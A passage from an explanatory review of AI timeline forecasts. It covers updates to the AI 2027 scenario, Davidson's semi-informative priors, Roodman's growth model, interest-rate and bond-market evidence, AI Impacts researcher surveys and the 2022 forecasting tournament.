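Forecasts based on these trends have needed revision quickly. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, published predictions for the year, and progress had overtaken them by March. The longest time horizon METR had measured rose from 5 hours 20 minutes in its January table to about 12 hours in February, when it measured Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra had again underestimated the pace of progress, this time over weeks and with far better data than in 2020.

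*AI 2027*, by contrast, has mostly predicted faster progress than has occurred. When GPT-5 came out, one LessWrong reader pointed out that the faster-than-exponential curve showed an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. Another noted that the scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the end of the month in which GPT-5 was released, and the best score was about 75%.

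The project checks its scenario by comparing the pace of real events with the scenario's pace. In April 2026 it estimated that events were moving at about 65% of that pace. In August its estimate was roughly 70–90%, depending on which measures it used and how it averaged them. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028.

Some of the less quantitative predictions have held up well. The scenario predicted that coding automation would be the theme of early 2026 and that the leading Chinese developer would be about six months behind the best American models. In August the gap was about seven months. But the scenario also predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which has not happened as far as the forecasters can tell. Their largest quantitative error was on public attention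 to AI, which a survey showed rising much less than they had predicted.

These grades need some caution because the forecasters graded themselves and changed their method between assessments. They dropped some predictions whose dates had passed, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. They also lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research when the scenario began, which changes the measured pace since then. The rise from 65% to 70–90% may therefore reflect these changes as well as faster progress.

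### The latest dates

The project's own medians for the automated coder moved forward twice in 2026, and in November its forecasters revised their views again.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier than in April | Slightly earlier than in April |
| November 2026 | A more advanced milestone likely in 2027 | A more advanced milestone likely in 2027 |

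In August, Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, gave the automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. His model had produced 70% and nearly 90%, and he lowered both because they seemed too confident.

The November milestone is the *superhuman AI researcher*, the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all think it will more likely than not arrive in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

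The change came mainly from a METR report on Anthropic, published on 5 November, which suggested that AI was already speeding up AI research there. Lifland and colleagues took it to imply that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. By that measure, events had gone from behind *AI 2027* to five months ahead of it.

Several simple extrapolations give dates that mostly fall between July and December 2027. One extends recent gains in *research taste*, the ability to choose worthwhile experiments, in a straight line and gives July or September 2027. Another extends the speed-ups that AI companies' staff report and gives mid-2028. The full AI Futures Model gives a median of February 2027 when only the simulated histories in which AI sped up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026 are kept.

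The February date is the hardest to trust. Before the METR report, even the group's most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The surviving histories are a good guide to what comes next if the model was right and something unlikely happened, but if it was wrong, they may be the cases in which its errors happened to produce the right number. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause and reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the histories to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later.

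All these forecasts also depend on a report that outsiders can't properly check because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones explains in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR estimated that the total speed-up, including causes other than AI, was between 1.3 and 3 times. At the lower end, AI's contribution would be much too small to justify such a large revision. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought it was urgent, and they warned that their modelling might contain errors.

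Like the project's August forecasts, these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the revision goes in the right direction but that some people are taking it too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though not far under. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

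## What do the history of technology and financial markets suggest?

Forecasters who distrust both Cotra's anchors and METR's trend lines can make estimates without using the details of AI systems. Some people have looked at how long ambitious research projects usually take, where long-run economic growth is heading, or what investors seem to expect.

### Counting failed years

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learns only how much effort went into the field and that nobody has yet built AGI, meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI being built by 2036.

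Davidson starts from a rule that the mathematician Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. Each year of research counts as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and every value of that chance starts out equally likely. After 64 years without success, through the end of 2020, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and about 20% over the next 16 years.

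He thinks this is much too high, because the rule assumes a 50% chance of success in the very first year. In 1956 it would have given a 91% chance of AGI within a decade. He therefore lets the user choose the chance of success in the first year, *p*, which represents how hard the project looked before anyone tried. After *n* failed years, the chance of success within the next *m* years is:

**m ÷ (b + n + m), where b = 1/p − 1**

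The term *b* works like a stock of imaginary failures from before 1956. If *p* is 1/300, *b* is 299, and the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 is 16 ÷ (299 + 64 + 16), or about 4%. If *p* is 1/100, *b* is 99 and the chance is 16 ÷ 179, or about 9%. (The formula fixes one other input, which controls how quickly failures change the estimate. Reasonable alternatives made little difference.)

The result depends almost entirely on *p*. Davidson favoured values between 1/1,000 and 1/100, based on several comparisons that he called fairly weak. He listed 11 major successes in science and technology, which had taken a median of 75 years, but such a list leaves out the fields that failed. Mathematicians solve about one in 170 notable open conjectures each year. This was his best data, but he doubted that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI. He was also wary of high values because, if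 researchers are pursuing ten technologies as important as AGI, a high *p* for each would predict more upheavals per decade than anyone should expect.

The 64 years of failure have surprisingly little effect. If *p* is 1/300, they lower the yearly chance of success only to 1/364. Someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% can't justify that with the failures so far, and must have thought from the beginning that the project would probably take centuries.

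But a calendar year is a crude unit because some years contain far more research than others. Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in the total work researchers had done, and each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run.

| What counts as a trial | Low estimate of AGI by 2036 | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more total research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
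| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The estimates rise because AI research effort had been growing unusually fast. Davidson estimated its growth at about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole, so each year contained more trials than usual. The computation figure is also higher because he gave half the weight to a much later starting date, which leaves fewer failures to count. He gave each of the three versions a weight of 30% and reserved 10% for AGI being impossible. This gave a probability of AGI of about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave between 1% and 18% by 2036.

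Some of those inputs are already out of date. His cautious assumption was that the largest training run would cost $100 million by 2036, but GPT-4.5 cost about four times that in 2025. His aggressive assumption of $100 billion now looks closer to the truth. Using that figure with a central value for *p* raises the computation-based estimate from 7% to 13%.

Counting calendar years has the opposite effect. By the end of 2026 there will have been 70 failures, with ten years left until the end of 2036. With *p* at 1/300, the chance of AGI by then has fallen from 4.2% to 2.6%, while AI has advanced from GPT-3 to systems that complete programming tasks that take people hours. The formula leaves out this progress because its only evidence is that AGI doesn't exist yet. Davidson listed this among the method's weaknesses. In 2021 he thought it made the near-term estimates too high, since AI was then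 so far from AGI, but today it is more likely to make them too low.

### Extrapolating twelve thousand years of growth

David Roodman, Davidson's colleague at Open Philanthropy, fitted a model to estimates of gross world product going back to 10,000 BCE. In the model, published in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), the economy's growth rate depends on its size, with random shocks. Over most of history, the world economy grew faster as it got larger.

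Growth of this kind reaches infinity on a finite date, like the time-horizon curve that titotal criticised, because each doubling takes less time than the one before. In Roodman's model, the median year for infinite output is 2047, and there is an even chance that the world economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043, which would meet the growth-based definitions of TAI. The model fits past data fairly well. In a later version of the paper, Roodman (2026) reports that most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions, and the median year is still 2047.

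Roodman never treated 2047 as a forecast. Output can't be infinite, and the model implies that an explosion is essentially inevitable, which he called implausible. The model also fits the steady growth of recent decades poorly. The basic version leaves out natural resources. Including them removes the infinities but allows an explosion to turn into a collapse. Roodman concluded that the world economy is less stable than the last century suggests, and that the range of believable futures is wide.

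*Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman's Open Philanthropy essay about the model, describes how Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population in 1960. Their curve would reach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. They meant the date as a joke, but the data were real, and the trend broke within a decade. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

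Population may also explain why economic growth stopped accelerating. In his study of explosive growth for Open Philanthropy, Davidson points out that for thousands of years, more output meant more people, who produced more output and more ideas. In the late 19th century, richer societies began having fewer children, which broke this loop, and more capital and better technology alone weren't enough to keep growth accelerating. AI that could do people's work might restore the loop, since a richer economy could build more of it.

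This is a reason to think that sufficiently capable AI could transform the economy. It provides almost no evidence about when such AI will exist, because the data contain no information about AI. Roodman's date of 2047 is close to Cotra's 2052, but neither is much evidence for the other.

### Would interest rates reveal it?

Investors do have information about AI, and they lose money if they ignore it. In January 2023 Halperin, Mazlish and Chow (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argued that if investors expected TAI soon, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high. ("EMH" is the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices reflect what investors know.)

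Suppose people expect AI to make them far richer in twenty years. They have less reason to save now, and some would like to borrow against their future wealth. With more borrowers and fewer lenders, the interest rate has to rise. Now suppose they expect AI to kill everyone. They have little reason to save in that case either, so the rate rises again. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, develop the argument formally. In a standard textbook version:

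**real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly chance of catastrophe + γ × expected growth − ½γ² × variance of growth**

Here γ measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If γ is 2, one more percentage point of expected growth adds two points to the interest rate. The last term lowers the rate because people save more when the future is uncertain.

In the original post, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They argued that either TAI was unlikely within that time or financial markets were badly underestimating it.

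Low interest rates are stronger evidence against near-certainty of TAI than against a moderate chance of it. Suppose a bond makes a single payment in 30 years, and that payment would be worthless to its owner if TAI came first, because he would be dead or too rich to need the money. If investors give this a 20% chance, the bond loses a fifth of its price, which adds only about 0.7 percentage points to its yearly yield. A 50% chance would add about 2.3 points. These are upper limits, since the payment would probably keep some value. Nobody knows what real rates would have been without AI, so an effect of that size is hard to detect. Investors might also see some chance of long stagnation, which would lower rates.

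It is also hard for an investor who thinks the market is wrong to correct it. If she expects TAI in 15 years, she can bet that bond prices will fall. But she profits only if other investors come to agree with her while money is still useful, and she may run out of funds first.

Other replies question whether expecting transformative AI would raise interest rates. The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), objected that economic growth isn't all of one kind. If some of it consists of new goods, such as medical treatments that nobody can buy today, people might save to afford them. People who fear extinction may also keep saving, because their choices matter only if they survive.

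Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, found a further reason for rates to rise. In his model, AI takes over the work and the income goes to those who control the AI. Each household's share depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, so wealth held before then is especially valuable, and interest rates are substantially higher in the years before TAI.

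A year later he published a different model with the opposite result. According to the abstract, which Marginal Revolution reprinted in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in the model rises from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. AI might enrich shareholders while people who buy safe bonds expect to be worse off and therefore want to save more.

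### What bonds did when new models came out

If theory can't settle the direction, it makes sense to look at how prices respond to news about AI. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied US government bonds around the dates when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI released major models. The July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025.

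Yields on long-term bonds fell, at some maturities by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point, and the decline lasted about six weeks. To check whether this could be chance, the economists repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. For bonds of five years or more, the real declines were larger than almost all the random ones over a window from 15 trading days before a release to 15 trading days after it. The result stayed significant after a correction for testing many bonds at once, but it did not with a window twice as long.

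They then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Its median date for general AI moved earlier near 17 of the releases and later near the other 13. Yields fell clearly only near the 17 that seemed to be good news about the pace of progress. This makes a coincidence less likely, although some results lose statistical significance if certain pairs or trios of dates are removed. The declines began two or three weeks before the releases. News may have leaked, since outside testers sometimes see a model early, but we would also expect early movement if something unrelated was affecting bonds.

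Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, on the simplest reading of the theory, the average release either lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. Both are hard to believe. If the effects on growth were permanent, 30 releases over three years would have lowered expected annual growth by about 1.5 points, which is most of the growth a rich country normally expects. And it would be strange for investors to conclude from unexpectedly fast AI progress that AI was less likely to change the world.

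Several economists have offered explanations in which investors can be optimistic about AI while yields fall:

- The gains may go to shareholders while the people who buy safe bonds expect less, as in Maresca's second model.
- They may go to wealthy households that save most of what they receive, which raises the demand for bonds.
- Faster growth would bring in more tax, which makes government debt safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron argue this in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*.

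The price of insurance against an American default mostly didn't move around the releases, which gives little support to the last explanation. Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which only the developer can run, but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. This may favour explanations based on who receives the gains, since investors perhaps expect open models to spread the benefits more widely, but other differences between the releases could also explain it.

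Share prices add little evidence. The S&P 500 and the shares of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, mostly moved no differently around the releases than at other times. Andrews and Farboodi had reason to concentrate on bonds, because a share price reflects both expected profits and the value investors put on having money later, which are hard to separate.

These studies weaken the original argument that low rates mean late TAI. If good news about AI can lower rates, investors might expect TAI and still accept a low yield. They could also expect very capable AI soon but think it will take decades to affect the economy. The studies suggest that bond investors react to AI news, but don't give a date for TAI. In a Mercatus Center interview recorded in March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth hadn't appeared in interest rates.

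### Why these methods usually give later dates

In a 2023 review, Epoch AI compared the main quantitative models and divided them into *inside-view* models, which use details of how AI might be built, and *outside-view* models, which rely on broad historical patterns.

| Model | View | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | Inside | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
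| Copying a human brain in software | Inside | 25% | 88% | 2064 |
| Davidson's failed trials | Outside | 11% | 20% | After 2100 |
| Earlier leaps in economic growth | Outside | 8% | 21% | After 2100 |
| Counting major AI discoveries | Outside | 8% | 15% | After 3000 |

The growth-leap model uses the number of times the world economy doubled between earlier shifts to faster growth. The discovery model combines a guess about what fraction of the necessary insights researchers already have with the assumption that new ones will keep arriving at a steady rate.

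Most of the difference comes from the right-hand tail. Cotra estimates how much computation would probably be enough and when someone could afford it, so on her assumptions the wait has a likely end, whereas Davidson's framework has no such endpoint. If a trial is a calendar year and *p* is 1/300, the median date was 363 years away in 2020, and every year without AGI moves it two years later. Epoch AI suggests that the long tails represent futures in which TAI needs several breakthroughs that nobody has foreseen. That possibility deserves some weight, but the outside-view models give it a great deal because they exclude any evidence that could rule it out.

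A model that ignores the details of AI doesn't always produce a late date. Roodman's, which the review leaves out for lack of an explicit AI forecast, produces an early one because it assumes that growth accelerates. The choice of historical pattern therefore matters as much as the decision to use one.

Combining the models doesn't avoid the problem, because the result depends heavily on how much the people combining them trust each method. Epoch AI's staff gave Cotra's model half the weight and Davidson's 28%, and the weighted average had a median of 2089.

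The main omission from the historical methods is evidence from the last few years, including what AI can do, how quickly it is improving and how much it already helps with research. Davidson intended his 8% as a starting point that people would adjust using such evidence. To move from 8% to 50%, they would need evidence that is about 12 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. That would be strong evidence, but a forecaster who finds METR's measurements convincing could reasonably think they provide much of it.

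## What do surveys of AI researchers say, and how reliable are they?

Another approach is to ask AI researchers, who know a good deal about the recent progress that the historical methods leave out. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports the latest results. The median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, was 2042.

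### How AI Impacts arrives at a date

AI Impacts invites every researcher who published at certain leading conferences and journals in a given year and whose address it can find, rather than choosing people by reputation. In 2016 and 2022 it used two machine-learning conferences, and since 2023 it has used six venues, which gives about 20,000 people. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". Researchers received about $50 for taking part, and 15% of those contacted responded.

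The latest survey had a lower response rate. The Hungarian business site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations in December 2024 and received 2,052 answers, or 10%. AI Impacts had invited nearly a quarter of these respondents by mistake, and removing them left 1,580.

Each respondent sees a random selection of the questions. The HLMI question, which AI Impacts reproduces in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, tells people to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted as a juror, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". They must also assume that no major disruption holds back science. The question then comes in one of two formats:

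- *Fixed probabilities*: by what year will there be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI?
- *Fixed years*: how likely is HLMI by each of three dates, such as 10 or 20 years from now?

Either format gives three points on a graph of probability against time. AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to each person's points, giving a curve that starts at zero, rises towards 100% and can have a long tail on the right. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three points, and AI Impacts uses the closest fit. It then averages everyone's curves, year by year. The published median is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

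This average shows little about how far researchers agree. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2023 average reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. An average of 10% could come from a thousand people who all gave 10%, or from a hundred who gave 100% and nine hundred who gave zero.

### Four surveys in eight years

| Survey | Responses analysed | Median for HLMI | Median for full automation of labor |
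|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

(The 2059 comes from AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*. Later publications round it to 2060, which is why people describe the next change as 13 years.)

The HLMI date barely changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The obvious explanation is that OpenAI released ChatGPT during those months. AI Impacts also expanded the survey from two venues to six, so part of the change could come from asking different people, although the researchers described the two groups as similar. A large revision can be reasonable, since one surprising system can show people that they had misjudged the whole problem, but it does suggest that the earlier estimate of 2060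 never deserved much weight.

All three revisions moved the date earlier. A median drifts later as time passes if forecasters learn nothing new, so progress was evidently faster than researchers expected each time. Three revisions are too few to prove that researchers habitually update too slowly, but anyone who confidently expects the next survey to give an earlier date should probably move their own estimate earlier now.

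Müller and Bostrom's even older survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, which they reposted in 2025, found a median of 2040–2050 for HLMI. That range includes 2042, but the survey used an older, weaker definition of HLMI, so researchers now give a similar date for something much harder.

The survey answers behind the 2042 date are also two years old, so the date is best read as what researchers thought at the end of 2024. AI Impacts took about 21 months to publish the answers, and respondents answered before developers released any of the systems in METR's table of time horizons except GPT-4.

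In a smaller, more recent survey, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. The Romanian site Playtech reports the results in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). About 22% thought AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years, and another 19% in three to five years. About 52% thought AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. This definition leaves out physical work and sets no condition on cost, so these answers don't show that researchers have moved their HLMI date by a decade or more. With 103 people, each percentage could also be off by up to ten points through chance alone.

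### The gap between tasks and occupations

The last column of the table shows the most awkward result in the series. Full automation of labor (FAOL) should be barely harder than HLMI, yet its median date was 69 years later than HLMI's in the 2023 survey and 56 years later in the latest one.

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts doesn't require any individual researcher to be inconsistent, because AI Impacts asks some people about HLMI and others about FAOL, as the LessWrong post *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains. But it assigns the questions at random, so the two groups should have similar views. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether researchers expect AI that does everything better than people to go unused, including in AI research, for several generations. Grace and colleagues were also puzzled by the gap.

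Differences in the questions probably explain part of the gap. Before the FAOL question, respondents answer questions about particular occupations and are asked to think of a job they expect to be among the last to be automated, so they may have a surgeon or a priest in mind. People who get the HLMI question see only the phrase "every task" and may picture something more typical. Some respondents may also assume that employers and regulators have to accept the automation of a job, even though the definition requires only that machines to do it could be built.

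The gap in years also exaggerates the disagreement, because the average FAOL curve is very flat near 50%, so a small change in people's probabilities moves the median a long way. If we approximate each of the 2023 curves with a lognormal (a standard long-tailed shape) that passes through its published 10% and 50% dates, lowering the probabilities by five points would delay the HLMI median by about four years and the FAOL median by nearly twenty. The same curves give HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and FAOL a bit under 20%, which is still a very large difference for two descriptions of nearly the same ability.

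Nobody has shown which question gets better answers. Thinking about particular jobs might make people more realistic, or it might just draw their attention to whatever sounds hardest. Quoted dates nearly always come from the HLMI question alone, and AI Impacts itself described its 2022 figure as biased because it left out the FAOL answers. Using the same rough curves, giving the two questions equal weight would move the 2023 survey's median from 2047 to about 2070. If the curves had a similar shape in the latest survey, the combined median would be about 2060.

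The date also depends on whether a survey asks for the year by which an event reaches a fixed probability or for its probability by a fixed year. Sarma and colleagues note that framing can move the date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. People who estimate probabilities for fixed years tend to give later dates. AI Impacts uses both formats and averages the results, which is sensible, but there is no reason to think the truth lies halfway between them.

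AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical since 2016, so a constant bias should distort the trend less than it distorts any single date. The fall from 2061 to 2042 is therefore better evidence than the 2042 date itself. Trends still need some care, because between 2016 and 2022 the FAOL median moved almost thirty years later while the HLMI median moved two years earlier, and it is hard to think of any news about AI that would justify both changes.

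### How respondents did on smaller milestones

The surveys also ask about narrower tasks, and enough time has passed to check some of those forecasts. In 2016 researchers gave AI an even chance of writing good high-school essays by 2026, but language models could do this by about 2023. The researchers also expected that by 2024 AI would translate about as well as an amateur fluent in both languages, which was roughly right.

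The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected progress in mathematics to be much slower than it has been. They thought AI would need about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, an American contest for undergraduates. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The two contests are different, but AI that could do this in 2025 is unlikely to need another 25 years to match the best Putnam entrants.

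Researchers' forecast for folding laundry, by contrast, was too early. They expected a robot to do it as well and as fast as a shop assistant within about six years, but by 2022 no robot could. This kind of error matters for HLMI because HLMI includes physical work, so its date depends on whichever ability comes last. Researchers could predict mathematical ability far too late and still predict HLMI too early.

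The 2023 respondents gave AI at least an even chance of being able to do each of three things by 2028: build a payment-processing website from scratch, download and fine-tune a language model without help, and produce a song that listeners can't tell from a popular musician's new release. Agents can now complete software tasks that take people many hours, so AI has probably reached the first two early. The 2023 respondents had already given earlier dates than the 2022 group for 21 of 32 milestones, according to IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*.

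These examples can't establish how accurate the forecasts were. If people's 50% dates are well judged, about half of the events should come before them, so early arrivals alone don't show that the forecasts were wrong. The famous cases also tend to be the ones where AI did something impressive. A proper test would include every milestone on the list, whether or not it had been reached, and would require settling disputes about wording, such as what counts as a good essay. Even then, it would only test forecasts a few years ahead, and the HLMI date is much further away.

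### The people who don't answer

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 didn't take part. In the comments on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), one reader argued that people who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" point of view.

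AI Impacts has a fairly good reply to the general complaint about its response rate. A rate of around 10% is normal for a survey with more than 20,000 invitations. The invitation is vague, so most people don't know what the survey will ask until they open it. Only about 15% of those who look at the questions leave without answering any, and 95% of those who start answering finish the survey.

AI safety specialists can't account for much of the result either. Only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and this group probably includes almost every respondent who works on AI safety. Even if all of them gave HLMI a 90% chance by 2047, excluding them would lower the average for that year from 50% to about 45% and move the median about four years later. That shift would be noticeable, but much smaller than the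 effect of asking about occupations instead of tasks.

The differences that AI Impacts has been able to measure suggest, if anything, that the published date is too late. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and those who did respond expected HLMI sooner. (Women were only about two-thirds as likely to respond as the average, but they were about a tenth of the people invited, so their absence can't have moved the date much.)

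The AI Impacts surveys probably also underrepresent researchers at the leading AI companies, because invitations go to people who publish at certain venues and those companies publish there less than they used to. These researchers see new systems months before anyone else, and many would presumably give earlier dates. Their wealth and careers also depend partly on fast progress, so including them might not make the average more accurate.

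The response rate fell from about 17% in 2022 to 15% in 2023 and 10% in the latest survey. A change in who replies could explain some of the shift in the forecast from 2047 to 2042.

### Why ask AI researchers at all?

Knowing how to build AI doesn't obviously help predict when a particular kind of AI will arrive. Researchers get better at guessing which experiments will work because they usually see the results within days or weeks, but nobody gets that kind of practice with forecasts for the 2040s. Most researchers also specialise in one small part of the field, while the date of HLMI depends on chip supply, investment and progress in areas they don't follow. In a study of political experts over about twenty years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that specialists predicted events in their own field little better than well-informed outsiders.

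There is also some direct evidence about AI, though it is weak. BreezyScroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* cites a 2012 study in which experts' long-range predictions were no more accurate than the public's, and the philosopher Émile Torres, who argues that polls of AI experts have a poor record. Human-level AI didn't exist in 2012, so a study from that year could identify forecasts that had already failed but not which later dates would turn out to be right.

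The disagreement among respondents is another reason for doubt. AI Impacts acknowledges that their answers differ so much that most must be far off, although the average could still be good. Averaging works when people make separate mistakes, because these tend to cancel out. It doesn't remove a mistake that nearly everyone makes, and the jump in forecasts after ChatGPT looks like the correction of such a mistake.

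AI Impacts doesn't claim that the dates are reliable. It argues that they are worth collecting because governments have to act on some guess about the future of AI, whether or not they admit it. When nobody has a trustworthy model, the guesses of a few thousand fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of the official making the decision.

A survey can also correct false claims about what researchers believe, even if their beliefs turn out to be wrong. In a survey of 2,778 published researchers, most of whom had no special interest in the subject, the combined forecast gave even odds that machines would outdo humans at everything by 2047. That makes it hard to dismiss the idea as a sales pitch from a few company bosses, as people sometimes do.

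Forecasters who build models borrow heavily from one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the researchers who answer the AI Impacts surveys have probably never read the forecasting literature, which is another advantage of surveying them. They watched the same products come out, so their views aren't fully independent either, but they moved their dates earlier without relying on the forecasters' models.

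## What do forecasting panels and platforms say?

Researchers who fill in the AI Impacts surveys answer alone, and nobody scores their answers for accuracy. Other projects recruit people with a record of accurate forecasts, have them argue with one another, or reward them for being right. The best known are a tournament held in 2022, an expert panel that began in 2025, and the website Metaculus. Their median dates for AGI, or something close to it, range from 2032 to 2060.

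### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 80 were *superforecasters*, people with a track record of unusually accurate forecasts. The other 89 were experts on AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general. Participants refined their forecasts in teams over four stages, and each team wrote up its main arguments. The institute gave prizes for good explanations.

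Because it is hard to reward someone in 2022 for being right about 2060, the institute used *reciprocal scoring* for the long-range questions. This method rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will answer. It works if careful people tend to end up near the truth, but it gives them no reward for correcting a mistake they think all the others have made.

One question was when "advanced AI" would exist, defined as a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to identify it as a machine, answer questions in many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. The median was 2046 both for the experts as a whole and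 for the nine AI specialists among them.

The superforecasters gave much later dates when the institute asked about larger changes. In a survey after the tournament, they put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13%, where AGI meant cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or an equally profound transformation. They put the chance of transformative AI by 2070 at only 3.8%, defined as a year in which world output exceeds its earlier peak by more than 15%. This threshold is lower than Cotra's, which is growth of 20–30%.

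Some of the answers are inconsistent. The superforecasters gave the same burst of growth a 3% chance by 2100, less than they gave it by 2070. About 26% of them thought AGI by 2070 was at least as likely as not, yet 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years. Respondents apparently answered each question separately, so small differences between their long-range probabilities mean very little.

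### Their numbers in Cotra's model

Several tournament questions resembled inputs to Cotra's model. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar entered the superforecasters' medians in Cotra's spreadsheet.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
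| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| That cost doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Better algorithms halve the requirement every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

(The first row uses Cotra's corrected figure from 2022.)

With the superforecasters' numbers, the chance that a project could afford to train TAI by 2050 fell from about 46% to 20%, and the median date moved to about 2090, though Hadshar's other post gives about 2080. The optimistic ends of the superforecasters' ranges gave a date of about 2065, and the pessimistic ends gave a date after 2100. All of these results used Cotra's estimate of the computation needed for training, because the tournament had no question about it.

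The assumption that spending would grow slowly did the most to delay the date to 2090. If the largest training run costs $35 million in 2024 and the cost doubles every 8.4 years, it reaches about $300 million in 2050. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, cost more than that. The $35 million figure for 2024 was already too low in 2023. The 2090 date therefore illustrates how sensitive Cotra's model is to spending, but there is no reason to use it as a forecast today.

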